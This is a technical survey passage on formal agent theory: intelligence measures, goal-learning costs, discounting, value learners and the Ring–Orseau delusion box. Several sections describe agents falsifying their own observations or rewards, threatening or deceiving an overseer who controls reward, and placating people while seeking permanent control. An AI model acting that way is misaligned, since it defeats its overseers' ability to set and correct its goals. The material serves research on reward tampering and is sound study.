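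The translation also works for an agent that is uncertain about its environment, if one translates its beliefs as well. Suppose an agent has a fixed utility function u and gives weight w_ν to each reward-free environment ν. Let μ_ν be the environment that combines ν with u by the formula above. Every policy has the same value in ν as in μ_ν, so the sums of these values weighted by w_ν are also equal. An agent that knows its goal is therefore equivalent to a reward-maximising agent that is certain that rewards follow u. AIXI lacks this certainty because its universal mixture contains every computable rule for handing out rewards. AIXI has to learn which rule applies from the rewards it receives.

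### A lamp and two possible goals

A small example shows how much this difference in knowledge affects reward. At each step, an agent switches a lamp on or off and sees the result. Its goal is either "on" or "off", with equal prior odds, and never changes. The reward is 1 when the lamp matches the goal and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ is 0.9 and the first reward counts in full, so the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on.

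An agent that knows the goal gets a reward of 1 at every step, for a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

An agent that has to learn the goal from rewards gets the first step right with probability 1/2. Its first reward, whether 0 or 1, reveals the goal, so it gets every later step right. Its value is 0.5 + 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.5.

The stricter translation replaces the reward signal with the expected reward given the observations. The observations only show whether the lamp is on, so the expected reward is 1/2 at every step, and every policy has a value of 5.

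The lamp and the possible goals are the same in all three cases. In the second case, the agent loses half a point because it has to learn the task, a problem Legg and Hutter warned about. An agent that averages 9.5 over the two goals may therefore be just as capable as one that scores 10.

The cost is small here because there are only two possible goals. Replace the lamp with n buttons, exactly one of which gives a reward of 1 when pressed, and let each button be equally likely to be the right one. The best an uninformed agent can do is to try the buttons one after another and stay with the one that pays. It finds the right button at step j with probability 1/n for each j from 1 to n, and collects γ^(j−1)/(1−γ) from then on. Averaging over j gives a value of

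(1 − γ^n) / (n(1−γ)²).

For n = 2 and γ = 0.9 this is 0.19/0.02 = 9.5, as before.

| Possible goals | γ = 0.9, goal known | γ = 0.9, learned from reward | γ = 0.99, goal known | γ = 0.99, learned from reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 | 100 | 99.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.5 | 100 | 95.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.0 | 100 | 63.4 |

With 100 buttons and γ = 0.9, an agent that has to learn its goal expects a tenth of what an informed agent gets. This is partly because the effective horizon is short, so most of the weight falls on steps before the agent finds the right button. With γ = 0.99, it expects almost two thirds.

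Rewards are even less useful for a goal that matters only once. If the lamp has to be in the right state at step 100, and there is no reward at any other step, the agent learns its goal too late to act on it. Its chance of success is 1/2, however capable it is, whereas a single word from the tester would have raised it to 1. Legg and Hutter's reward channel avoids the need for language, but an agent can use it to learn only goals that come up repeatedly or come with some hint along the way.

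An agent can also use rewards as a sensor, to learn about the world rather than about its goal. Suppose the agent knows its goal is "on" but the lamp is in a locked room. The lamp starts on or off with equal odds, and pressing a button toggles it. If a goal system can observe the lamp and sends a reward at each step, the agent learns the lamp's state from the first reward and again achieves a value of 9.5. If the goal system can read only the history of button presses, it can do no better than award 1/2 at every step, and the value of every policy is again 5. To turn a utility function over hidden states into one over histories, someone has to supply beliefs about those states.

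### How the prior weighs goals and dynamics

The lamp example also had to assume how likely each goal was. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the universal prior makes this decision for all goals at once. It gives each environment μ, with its rewards included, a single weight 2^(−K(μ)). They use the same weights to measure intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in μ and the sum runs over all computable reward-summable environments. The goal affects the weight only through its contribution to the length of the shortest program for the whole.

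The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, proposed a measure with separate priors for goals and environments. He wanted it to fit humans and practical AI systems, which are general to some degree but specialised for particular environments and goals. His *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) restates the definition. A goal g is a function from finite histories to rewards. The "pragmatic general intelligence" of an agent is then

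Π(π) = Σ p(μ) · q(g, μ) · τ(g, μ, |T|) · V(π, μ, g, T),

summed over environments μ, goals g and time intervals T.

- p(μ) is the weight of the environment.
- q(g, μ) is the weight of the goal in that environment.
- τ is 1 if it makes sense to judge progress on this goal over an interval of length |T|, and 0 if it doesn't.
- V(π, μ, g, T) is the expected sum of rewards during the interval, without discounting.

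Goertzel also defines an "efficient" version, which divides each contribution by the computational resources the agent used.

The definition doesn't guarantee a finite result, because intervals have no weights of their own and even a goal with a single natural time scale can be pursued during infinitely many of them. If a goal yields 1/2 per step and its natural time scale is ten steps, each ten-step interval contributes 5 times the same positive weight, and the sum is infinite. Goertzel restricts the definition to cases where the sum converges. Covering the other cases would require giving the intervals weights with a finite sum, which would be another form of discounting.

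Goertzel's agent receives its current goal as an input, along with its observations and rewards. An agent that understands this input is in the same position as the lamp agent that scores 10, but understanding it requires something like the language comprehension that Legg and Hutter didn't want to assume. An agent that can't interpret the goal can still treat it as one more observation and learn from the rewards, as in Legg and Hutter's framework.

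(Goertzel uses the phrase "goal system" too, but for something different. He means the part of an advanced AI's own code that contains its goals, which he expects it to revise. Legg and Hutter's goal system is separate from the agent and sets the task.)

Splitting the prior into p and q still allows any set of weights for pairs of environments and goals, because p(μ) can be the total weight of all pairs that contain μ, and q(g, μ) can be the share of that total that belongs to g. The split matters because it lets a designer choose the two parts separately, for instance by keeping a universal prior over environments and giving weight only to goals that people actually have.

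Making the goal's weight independent of the environment is a real restriction, however. Suppose, with invented figures, that a world takes 1,000 bits to describe, 200 of which are an arbitrary code that opens a door, and that the goal is to enter this code. A separate description of the goal takes about 200 bits, because it has to spell out the code. A joint description can refer to the code in the world, which might add only 20 bits. A joint prior then gives this pair a weight of about 2^(−1020), while a prior with independent factors gives it about 2^(−1200), smaller by a factor of 2^180. Goals that refer to particular things in the world are therefore much more likely under a joint prior.

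The choice also determines what an agent can learn about its goal before it receives any reward. Suppose the lamp has a red or a blue label. Under a joint prior, the agent may believe that a red label goes with the goal "on" 90% of the time. If it sees a red label, it switches the lamp on and has a value of 0.9 + 9 = 9.9. With independent factors, the agent learns nothing about the goal from the label, and the value stays at 9.5.

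Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI's uncertainty similarly in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They define an environment as dynamics plus a reward function, which assigns a number to each combination of state transition and action. Both are unknown to AIXI, which treats all computable dynamics and reward functions as hypotheses and assigns higher probability to simpler ones. Genewein and colleagues therefore name the goal as a separate component but, like Legg and Hutter, still count it as part of the environment.

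They describe each reward as giving only partial information about the task. In the lamp example, one reward was enough to identify the goal only because the prior contained two goals. Under the universal mixture, a reward of 1 for switching the lamp on is also compatible with the goal "on for the first thousand steps, then off". That goal has less weight because it takes more bits to describe, but no reward in the first thousand steps can rule it out. An agent that knew the goal from the start would not have this uncertainty.

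Genewein and colleagues also explain why AIXI explores without an exploration bonus. Actions likely to reduce its uncertainty about the dynamics or the reward function help it get more reward later, so they already have a higher value. This is why the agent with a row of buttons keeps trying new ones until it finds the one that gives reward. AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment.

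### Moving the time preference into the environment

Legg and Hutter also moved the treatment of time into the environment. They wanted a single definition of intelligence rather than a different one for every γ, so they dropped the discount weights and relied on the reward-summable condition to keep the value finite:

V(π, μ) = E(r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + …) ≤ 1.

They note that such rewards can be seen as already including a time preference. Any discounted problem can be put into this form. If the original rewards are r_t and the weights γ_t sum to Γ_1, the new environment gives a reward of γ_t·r_t/Γ_1 at step t. The new total can't exceed 1, and every policy's undiscounted value is its old discounted value divided by Γ_1. With γ = 0.9, the lamp environment would give 0.1 for a match at the first step, 0.09 at the second and 0.081 at the third, and the values 10 and 9.5 would become 1 and 0.95.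 The rewards for resting at the foot of Legg and Hutter's playground slide, 1/32 and then 1/64, are also of this kind.

However, not all reward-summable environments favour early rewards. An environment may give a reward of 1 when the agent solves a puzzle and nothing before or after, no matter how long the agent takes. An agent that knows it is in this environment has no reason to hurry. The class therefore includes tasks that call for very different time preferences, and an agent that doesn't know which one it faces has to average over them.

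The weights in this average come from the universal prior. For each k, there is an environment that gives a reward of 1 for the right action at step k and nothing at any other step. A program for this environment needs to contain little more than k, so the environment's weight is 2^(−K(k)), up to a constant factor. These environments alone give a reward at step k a weight in the average roughly proportional to 2^(−K(k)). This is the discount that Hutter favoured in 2003 and had replaced with quadratic weights by 2006. Making the rewards summable removes the parameter γ, but the time preference then depends on the prior, and so on the choice of universal computer.

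Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the condition restricts the class of environments. The condition also means that an agent that has already received a total reward of 0.99 can receive at most 0.01 more, whatever else happens in the world. Once the total reaches 1, every policy is equally good, because none can earn anything more.

Summable rewards are also awkward for a practical test. If each reward is worth half as much as the one before, the first step accounts for half of the possible total, before the agent has had a chance to learn. The first ten steps account for 99.9% of it, so a tester who stops there has a nearly final score. But if an environment gives a reward only at step one million, every agent has a score of 0 until then, and a tester who stops after ten steps learns nothing from the score.

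In *Measuring Universal Intelligence* (2010), José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe propose an "anytime" test, which can be stopped at any moment and gives a better estimate of an agent's intelligence the longer it runs. They score the agent by its average reward per step instead of a bounded total. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the environments must be balanced, meaning that an agent acting at random has an expected average reward of 0.

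The Two Coins Game can be balanced by giving a reward of 1 for a right guess and −1/2 for a wrong one. A random guess is right with probability 1/3, so a random player's expected reward is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 per round. With fair coins, always guessing 1 gives an expected reward of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 per round, and always guessing 2 gives 1/4 − 3/8 = −1/8. These expected averages are the same after ten rounds as after a thousand, so scores from tests of different lengths are comparable. Hutter's objection to average reward, that it ignores what happens in any finite stretch of an infinite lifetime, doesn't apply to a test that ends.

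Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also require that the agent's actions can always affect its rewards within a limited number of steps, whatever it has done so far. This rules out the environment that gives one reward and then no more, as well as any environment in which the agent can make a fatal mistake. Legg and Hutter deliberately allow fatal mistakes. In one of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" Answering "Yes" wins the note until the 13th round, when the questioner shoots anyone who says it. If each note counts as a reward of 1/20, this environment is reward-summable and belongs to Legg and Hutter's class. They maintain that "Yes" is still the intelligent answer in the 13th round, given what the player knows, and that someone who survives by saying "No" was just lucky.

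## Utility functions in place of a reward signal, from 2011

Legg and Hutter's reward channel works as intended only if the agent can't take control of whatever sends the reward. In 2011, several researchers studied agents that can take control of it. They considered giving such an agent its own utility function instead of a reward signal. This doesn't change the best policy if the environment is known and nobody tampers with the signal. Much of the later work concerned what this function should take as input.

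### Dewey's two agents

The AI researcher Daniel Dewey argued in 2011 that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. The builders of such an agent have other goals, such as a clean house, and use reward as a means to them. The agent will therefore work against its builders whenever it can get more reward some other way. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, summarises Dewey as concluding that such agents will alter their environments to get rewards, whether or not this achieves what their designers wanted.

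Anja, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, gives the example of a man called Bob who presses a button whenever he approves of the agent's work. A smart enough agent could threaten Bob, deceive him, or have him replaced by someone more compliant. According to LessWrong's entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument about AIXI and its reward channel before 2011.

The argument applies only to agents that can reach the source of their reward. A chess program whose only actions are chess moves can't threaten its programmers, however much computing power it has.

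Dewey's alternative is an agent with a utility function U on complete histories. Write h′ for a complete history of m steps that begins with h, the history so far, and the next action a_t. The agent takes the action

a_t = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{h′} P(h′ | h, a_t) · U(h′),

where P is the agent's probability for each way its life might go. U can be any function of the actions and observations, so the agent needs no reward signal.

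Someone still has to write U down. Dewey's second agent, the value learner, is for designers who can't do that but can say what would count as evidence about the right U:

a_t = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{h′} P_1(h′ | h, a_t) · Σ_U P_2(U | h′) · U(h′).

P_1 has the same role as P above, and P_2(U | h′) is the probability that U is the right utility function, given everything that happens in h′. The LessWrong discussion *Value learners and wireheading* describes this agent as having a mutable value system and updating its distribution over utility functions as it interacts with the world.

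For example, suppose a person wants a lamp either on or off, each equally likely, and the agent sets it once. Acting immediately has an expected utility of 0.5. If the agent can ask first, and the person's answers are right 90% of the time, asking and complying has an expected utility of 0.9, so the value learner asks.

A poorly chosen P_2 would undermine this. If a signed note counted as certain proof of what the person wants, forging one would have an expected utility of 1, and the agent would prefer forging to asking. (Later work studied the case where the evidence is itself a reward signal.) The candidate utility functions also need a common scale. If "on" is worth 1 to one function and "off" is worth 100 to the other, the agent turns the lamp off even when it is 90% sure that the person wants it on, because 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.9 × 1.

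Mathematically, the value learner is a special case of Dewey's first agent, because the inner sum assigns each history h′ a single number and is therefore a utility function on histories.

### An agent that can rewrite its observations

Ring and Orseau asked what different agents would do if they could control their own inputs. They split the environment into an inner environment and a delusion box, which sits between the inner environment and the agent. Each action consists of an ordinary action for the inner environment and a program for the box. The box runs this program on each observation from the inner environment and passes the result to the agent. The box's initial program leaves observations unchanged.

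They compare four agents that use the same planning rule and the same prior ρ over computable environments, but have different utilities and weights:

| Agent | Utility at step k | Weight of step k, seen from step t |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward received | 1 for a fixed number of steps, then 0 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 if the observations show that the agent has just reached its goal, otherwise 0 (at most once) | 2^(−(k−t)) |
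| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicts its next observation correctly, otherwise 0 | 1 for a fixed number of steps, then 0 |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the prior weight of all environments that fit the history | 1 for a single step in the distant future, otherwise 0 |

Ring and Orseau present their results as statements with arguments, which are less rigorous than theorems with proofs. They assume that the agent has explored enough to think the box probably exists.

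The reward-seeking agent programs the box to output a reward of 1 at every step. Let p be its probability that the box exists and r̄ its average reward without using the box. Using the box is worth at least p per step, even if it earns nothing when there is no box. Leaving the box alone is worth at most p·r̄ + (1−p), even if the agent would earn the maximum in a world without a box. The first number is larger once

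p > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that earns 0.5 per step by honest work switches to the box by the time p passes 2/3, and one that earns 0.9 switches by the time p passes 0.91. The threshold is below 1 for any honest average below 1, so enough evidence for the box always makes the agent switch. This agent has to falsify only the reward, not the rest of its observations. Like Legg and Hutter, Ring and Orseau compare this behavior to drug use, but they note that the agent can still reason and receive information from the world.

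The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal to falsify, but it also uses the box. Suppose its goal is to see a finished house, which takes ten steps to build but can be shown in a single image. With weights that halve at every step, faking the image is worth at least p/2, and building the house is worth at most 2^(−10). The agent therefore uses the box when p exceeds 2^(−9), or about 0.2%.

This threshold is low because the discount is steep. With γ = 0.99 instead of 1/2, the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.99^9, or about 0.91. A more patient agent has to be surer of the box before it takes the shortcut, but it still eventually takes it.

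The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to output something easy to predict, such as endless zeros. The agent makes roughly −log₂ ρ(q) mistakes while learning an environment q with weight ρ(q), because each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining weight. If the true environment has weight 2^(−50) and all environments with a box together have weight 2^(−10) (both figures invented), the agent needs about 50 mistakes to learn the true environment exactly but only about 10 to become convinced that there is a box. It then uses the box to block out the real observations, since they might cause further mistakes.

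The knowledge-seeking agent gains by ruling out environments. Suppose four environments each have a prior weight of 1/4, and two of them contain a box. If the agent programs the box to output zeros and then sees zeros, it rules out the two environments without a box, and ρ(h) falls to 1/2. More zeros won't reduce ρ(h) further, because both remaining environments predict them. The agent has to look at the inner environment to reach 1/4. Ring and Orseau therefore argue that a knowledge-seeking agent that knows its environment won't consistently use the box, and they expect the learning agent to behave similarly.

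They then allow the environment to overwrite the agent's code. In a simple case, the only alternative to the agent's code is a "simpleton" program that always takes the same action and never gets reward. A reward-seeking agent with a box then receives a reward of 1 at every step for as long as its code stays intact, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive.

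In this setting, the prediction-seeking agent needs real observations to avoid danger, but these cause prediction errors. The goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use the box, or it might pursue its real goal instead. The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to survive, but survival alone doesn't give it new information.

### Why observations are not enough

The argument about the goal-seeking agent extends to any utility function that depends only on observations. An agent that is certain it has a box can produce whichever sequence of observations has the highest utility. Doing the actual task can at best produce an equally good sequence, and it usually takes longer. Computing reward in a separate goal system therefore doesn't prevent the problem if that system uses only sensor data. For example, a system that checks a camera image for a lit lamp would also reward a picture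 of a lit lamp.

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, gives the example of an agent that gets reward when its camera shows smiling human faces. A very capable agent could put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. People could punish the agent whenever they catch it tampering. But once the agent worked out that people control the reward, it would placate them while searching for a way to take control permanently.

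Dewey's utility function depends on actions as well as observations, so it could assign a utility of 0 to every history in which the agent reprograms the box. This is easy in Ring and Orseau's model, where the program for the box is a labelled part of each action. In the real world, an agent might alter its observations through a long series of ordinary movements that ends with it putting a photograph on a camera. Alex Mennen's *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) points out that a penalty on such actions would have to be perfect, since the agent would exploit any flaw in it.

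One could also build a knowledge-seeking agent, which Ring and Orseau think may be the most suitable design for artificial general intelligence. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) describes it as halfway between Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI, and as needing no teacher. Orseau proves that for some horizon functions it is asymptotically optimal, meaning it eventually does as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start. But a designer can't ask such an agent to clean a house. Hibbard objects that its utilities and weights are very specialised, and looks for a method that would work for many goals.

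### Utility computed on the model's states

Hibbard and Mennen both propose that the goal system should read the states of the agent's world model. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges them to be reasonably happy. That judgement depends on his mental model, which he inferred from observations, and he has a reason to avoid delusions that would make the model wrong.

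Let q be a program that may be running the world, s_k its internal state at step k, and w(q | h) the weight that q has after the history h. The value of a policy π is then

V(π | h) = Σ_q w(q | h) · E[γ_t u_q(s_1 … s_t) + γ_(t+1) u_q(s_1 … s_(t+1)) + … | q, π, h].

The agent averages the discounted utility of what would happen inside each program that fits the history, weighting each program q by w(q | h). Observations affect these weights but no longer determine the utility directly.

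Suppose an agent wants a lamp in the next room to be on. The lamp is equally likely to be on or off. The agent can look at it through a camera and flip a switch if necessary, or it can program a delusion box to show a lit lamp.

| Plan | Expected utility if the goal system reads the image | Expected utility if it reads the modelled lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Program the box to show a lit lamp | 1 | 0.5 |
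| Look, then flip the switch if the lamp is off | 1 | 1 |

A goal system that evaluates the image rates the plans equally, and any discount for the extra step makes it favour the box. In the agent's model, however, programming the box changes the image without changing the lamp. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.2 to a program in which the box is really a remote control that turns the lamp on. Using the box then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. The agent still prefers the switch, but it would use the box if the switch were broken, because the box might turn on the real lamp.

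Mennen's version uses a finite lifetime of m steps and deterministic programs. A program and a sequence of actions then determine everything that happens, so the utility function takes these two as its inputs. Write ℓ(q) for the length of q in bits. The agent takes the action

a_t = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{o_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{o_{t+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m} Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) · U(q, a_1 … a_m),

where the last sum runs over the programs that answer the actions a_1 … a_m with the observations o_1 … o_m. AIXI's formula has the same form if one writes out the mixture as a sum over programs, with the sum of rewards in the place of U. Mennen assumes that U is bounded, since the sum might not converge otherwise.

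Mennen was responding to Anja, who had earlier given AIXI a utility function on actions and observations. Anja replied that the two designs can express the same preferences. If U_ν is the utility function for environment ν, then

U(h) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · U_ν(h)

is a utility function on histories that leads to the same choices. So a function on histories can avoid the box, provided that it has the agent's beliefs about the world built into it. Anja still preferred to keep a separate function for each environment. If a program can approximate these functions from below, that doesn't guarantee that one can approximate the combined function from below, because calculating w(ν | h) requires dividing by the uncomputable probability ξ.

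Anja also proves that an agent with a well-specified utility function uses a delusion box only if the same action is useful enough in other environments to make it worthwhile. The proof assumes that the designers have identified every environment in which the action deludes the agent, and have given it a utility of 0 there. To illustrate how hard this is, Anja describes designers who want the agent to save a damsel in distress and write down the observations they expect from a rescue. The easiest way to produce those observations may be to save a princess in *Super Mario*.

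Hibbard's agent doesn't average over programs. It adopts the single program that best explains the history, weighing fit against length, but this program may be random. The agent therefore averages over the sequences of internal states z that it might have gone through:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z).

This is simpler, but if one program has 51% of the weight and another has 49%, the agent acts as if the first were certain. Hibbard also adds a training period, in which the agent gets utility for improving its model, before it switches to the intended utility function. He gives two worked examples to support his claim that such agents don't delude themselves, and acknowledges that he has no proof for a broad class of agents.

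An agent of this kind has no reason to delude itself, but it can still be mistaken. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard agrees that the method needs an accurate model, and adds that a bad model causes much simpler failures, just as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

### Utilities for an endless life

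Mennen's utility function assigns one number to a whole sequence of actions, which causes a problem when the sequence never ends. Suppose the agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step n gives a total utility of 1 − 1/n, while never pressing it gives 0. At every step, waiting allows a higher utility than pressing now. An agent that always picks the action with the best possible continuation therefore waits forever and gets 0, like Hutter's agent that never takes a holiday.

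Mennen avoids this with a continuity condition. If a series of action sequences matches a limiting sequence for more and more steps, their utilities must approach the utility of the limiting sequence. The button example violates this condition, because pressing the button later and later approaches never pressing it, but the utilities approach 1 while never pressing has utility 0. Mennen proves that if U is bounded and continuous, a best policy exists and the agent's rule finds it. Without continuity, the agent can pick a policy at step 1 that comes within a small ε of the supremum of expected utility, and follow it forever.

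Discounting is one way to guarantee continuity if the utility at each step is between 0 and 1 and depends only on what has happened so far. In any given program, the discounted totals of two action sequences that agree for the first n steps then differ by at most Γ_(n+1), which goes to 0 as n grows. With geometric weights and γ = 0.9, for example, actions after step 100 change the total by less than 0.0003.

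### Finding the goal inside a program

The value formula needs a function u_q for every program q, but programs can represent the same fact differently or leave it out. In the earlier example, the agent can toggle a lamp in a locked room with a button but never sees it. One program may store a 1 when the lamp is on and a 0 when it is off, while another does the reverse. A third may not store the lamp's state at all, since it doesn't affect the observations. All three predict the same observations, but a function that checks whether the stored bit is 1 gives opposite answers for the first two and has nothing to check in the third.

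More evidence doesn't distinguish the three programs, because every observation changes their weights by the same factor. If the program without a lamp is five bits shorter than the others, it always has 32 times the weight of each. The agent's behaviour then depends on how the designer defines utility for a world with no lamp.

This is also why Mennen's formula sums over programs. If an environment is only a rule assigning probabilities to percepts, the three programs are the same environment, and there are no internal states for a utility function to take as input.

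In Mennen's design, the utility function has to identify everything that happens in a given program and rate how desirable it is. This makes the agent well defined, but whoever writes the function must work out how to recognise lamps. If a camera shows the lamp, the designer can match each internal state with the image it produces. That method fails for anything the agent never observes.

Hibbard proposes that the designer describe in advance the things the utility function applies to, using text, images, sounds or mathematical descriptions. The agent looks for structures in its learned model that fit these specifications, and applies the utility function to them. A specification of a particular person might include their name, address and photograph. If nothing in the model fits, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard accepts that the specifications are assumptions about the world,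 so the method won't work in every environment, but he expects it to work for agents designed for the physical world.

Soares considers the problem unsolved even for a goal that looks objective. Suppose an agent's goal is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. To score a program, one has to find its atoms. A program that simulates quantum mechanics will contain something that roughly corresponds to atoms, but the correspondence may be convoluted and full of borderline cases. The agent may also discover new physics, as people did after centuries of believing Newton's. Soares calls this problem ontology identification and describes a 2011 paper by de Blanc as a preliminary examination of it.

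The agent faces a further difficulty if the real world is too complex for any program in the mixture to reproduce, because it can then only use approximations. Learning favours the ones that predict its observations well, but these may still be wrong about the things that matter to the utility function. Soares notes that a real agent is always in this position to some degree, because it is part of a world larger than itself.

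### Knowledge-seeking agents in a gridworld

Knowledge-seeking agents avoid this problem because their utility depends only on their own probabilities, whatever the states of their models represent. This also makes them easier to build. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), compared three kinds with an agent that follows AIXI's rule but uses a much smaller set of environments. The knowledge-seeking agents differ from it only in their utility functions:

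| Agent | Utility of a percept e | Average at a random source with known odds of 3 to 1 | When the percept is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | −ξ(e \| h, a) | −0.625 | −1 |
| Shannon | −log₂ ξ(e \| h, a) | 0.81 | 0 |
| Kullback–Leibler | The reduction in uncertainty about which environment is the true one | 0 | 0 |

(The AIXIjs web page of Aslanides prints the Shannon and Kullback–Leibler utilities with the opposite signs, which would reward the agent for avoiding new information.)

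The Square and Shannon agents look for percepts that they consider improbable. In a deterministic environment, these percepts are also informative. But a random source produces improbable percepts forever, even when there is nothing left to learn about it. The Kullback–Leibler agent gains nothing from such a source once it knows the odds.

Most of the experiments used a maze on a grid of 10 by 10 tiles. At each step the agent moves in one of four directions or stays put. It observes only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls, and receives a reward:

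- −1 for walking over an empty tile
- −10 for bumping into a wall
- 100, with probability 0.75, on the single dispenser tile.

The best policy is to find the dispenser and stay there, which yields an average of 75 per step. The agents used geometric discounting with γ = 0.99 and planned six steps ahead, using 600 random samples. Aslanides and colleagues averaged the results over 50 simulations per configuration.

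The agents used one of two kinds of model. In the first, the agent knows the maze and is uncertain only about which of the 100 tiles is the dispenser. In the second, it is uncertain about every tile separately, including where the walls are.

With the first model, the agent has nothing left to learn once it has found the dispenser. The Square and Shannon agents stay there because its payouts are the only remaining source of randomness. The Kullback–Leibler agent wanders at random and so explores slightly more of the maze. With the second model, all three explore more, and the Kullback–Leibler agent explores considerably more than the other two. In one run it found the dispenser early, moved on, and had discovered more than 90% of the maze by step 440. The AIXI-type agent effectively stopped exploring around step 150 with either model.

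In another experiment, one tile produced random percepts. The Square and Shannon agents got stuck on it, while the Kullback–Leibler agent explored normally.

The results for reward are less clear. Aslanides and colleagues report that the AIXI-type agent performed significantly better with the second model, which gave it more reason to explore. Aslanides's 2016 thesis reports lower average reward with the second model, because the agent kept exploring after it had found the only dispenser. The thesis also found that with the first model, the AIXI-type agent earned significantly less reward than the Square and Shannon agents, which don't seek reward. Aslanides had no good explanation for this. Random payouts attract those two agents and keep them at the dispenser, but that doesn't explain the difference, because the AIXI-type agent also stays there once it has found it.

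The short planning horizon makes it hard to apply these results to AIXI itself. With γ = 0.99, the next six steps carry only 6% of the total weight, so the agents ignored the other 94% when planning. The planner also requires a known range of possible utilities. The Shannon utility has no upper limit, so the experimenters had to choose one arbitrarily.

The thesis also includes a version of the delusion box. One tile in the maze modifies the agent so that every later percept carries the maximum reward. The AIXI-type agent searched for the dispenser as usual until this tile came within its six-step planning horizon. It then headed straight for the tile and did nothing useful afterward.

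## What the choice of discount decides, from 2011

Whether an agent maximises a reward signal or its own utility function, it has to weigh earlier steps against later ones. In 2006 Hutter compared discount weights mainly by how far ahead they make an agent look. From 2011, he and several colleagues showed that the weights also affect whether an agent keeps to its plans and whether it can ever learn to act well in an unknown environment.

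### Agents that abandon their plans

Many people would rather have $50 in three years and three weeks than $20 in three years, but would take $20 now over $50 in three weeks. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, note that hyperbolic discounting produces this reversal. It gives a reward d steps away the weight 1/(1 + κd), where κ is a positive number that sets how steeply the weight falls. With κ = 1 and steps of one week, the two sums compare as follows:

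| Weeks until the $20 | Discounted value of the $20 | Discounted value of the $50 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 156 | 0.13 | 0.31 | $50 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.57 | $50 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | tie |
| 0 | 20 | 12.50 | $20 |

The agent plans for almost three years to wait for the $50, then changes its mind in the last week, although it has learned nothing new. Under geometric discounting, the $50 is worth 2.5γ³ times as much as the $20 however far off they are, so the agent never changes its mind.

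An agent that foresees its change of mind has a reason to prevent it. In this example, it would pay up to 18 cents today to make the $20 unavailable. Lattimore and Hutter compare this to a recovering alcoholic who pours the drink away in the morning because the temptation comes in the evening. They treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game and prove that the game has an equilibrium, in which no player gains by deviating given what later players will do.

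An agent that doesn't foresee its changes of mind can do very badly. Suppose an agent counts only the present step and the next, and can collect a single reward at any step, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. Waiting one more step always brings a larger reward, so the agent always plans to collect at the next step and never collects anything. An agent with γ = 0.95 collects 4/5 at step 4, as it planned from the start. Many game-playing programs also look a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter presume that these programs rarely have this problem because few games have such a reward structure.

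To say which discounts avoid the problem, let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. A discount is time-consistent if, in every environment, the same policies are optimal for the agent at every step k. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this is the case exactly when, for each k, there is a positive number α_k such that

d(k, t) = α_k · d(1, t) for every t from k on.

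In other words, the agent may multiply all its remaining weights by a common factor as it ages, since this doesn't affect its ranking of policies, but it may not change their proportions. Suppose the ratio of the weights for two steps t_1 and t_2 changes between step 1 and step k, and the agent can choose either a reward of r at t_1 or a reward of 1 at t_2. It prefers the first if r is greater than the weight of t_2 divided by the weight of t_1. This threshold is different by step k, so the agent reverses its preference for any r between the old threshold and the new one.

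Now suppose the weights depend only on the delay, so that d(k, t) = f(t − k). For k = 2, the condition becomes

f(t − 2) = α_2 · f(t − 1) for every t from 2 on.

Therefore f(1) = f(0)/α_2, f(2) = f(0)/α_2² and so on, which makes the weights geometric with γ = 1/α_2. The economist Robert Strotz had obtained the corresponding result for continuous time in 1955.

Weights that also depend on the agent's age can be consistent without being geometric. Hutter's quadratic weights, 1/(t(t+1)), are attached to fixed time steps, so the ratio between the weights of any two steps never changes. But a given delay matters less as the agent ages. At step 10, a reward ten steps away counts 26% as much as an immediate one, and at step 1,000 it counts 98% as much. A designer who wants both consistency and a growing horizon therefore has to use weights that depend on the agent's age.

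### Two ways of learning to act well

A longer horizon lets an agent pursue more distant rewards, but it also gives the agent more to learn. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, asked whether an agent that starts out ignorant can eventually do as well as one that knows its environment. Let V*_t be the highest value that any policy can achieve from step t on, given the history so far, and let V_t be the value of the agent's own policy. Both are discounted sums divided by Γ_t, so the gap between them doesn't vanish merely because the weights shrink. For a given class of environments, an agent is

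- strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the gap V*_t − V_t goes to 0 as t grows
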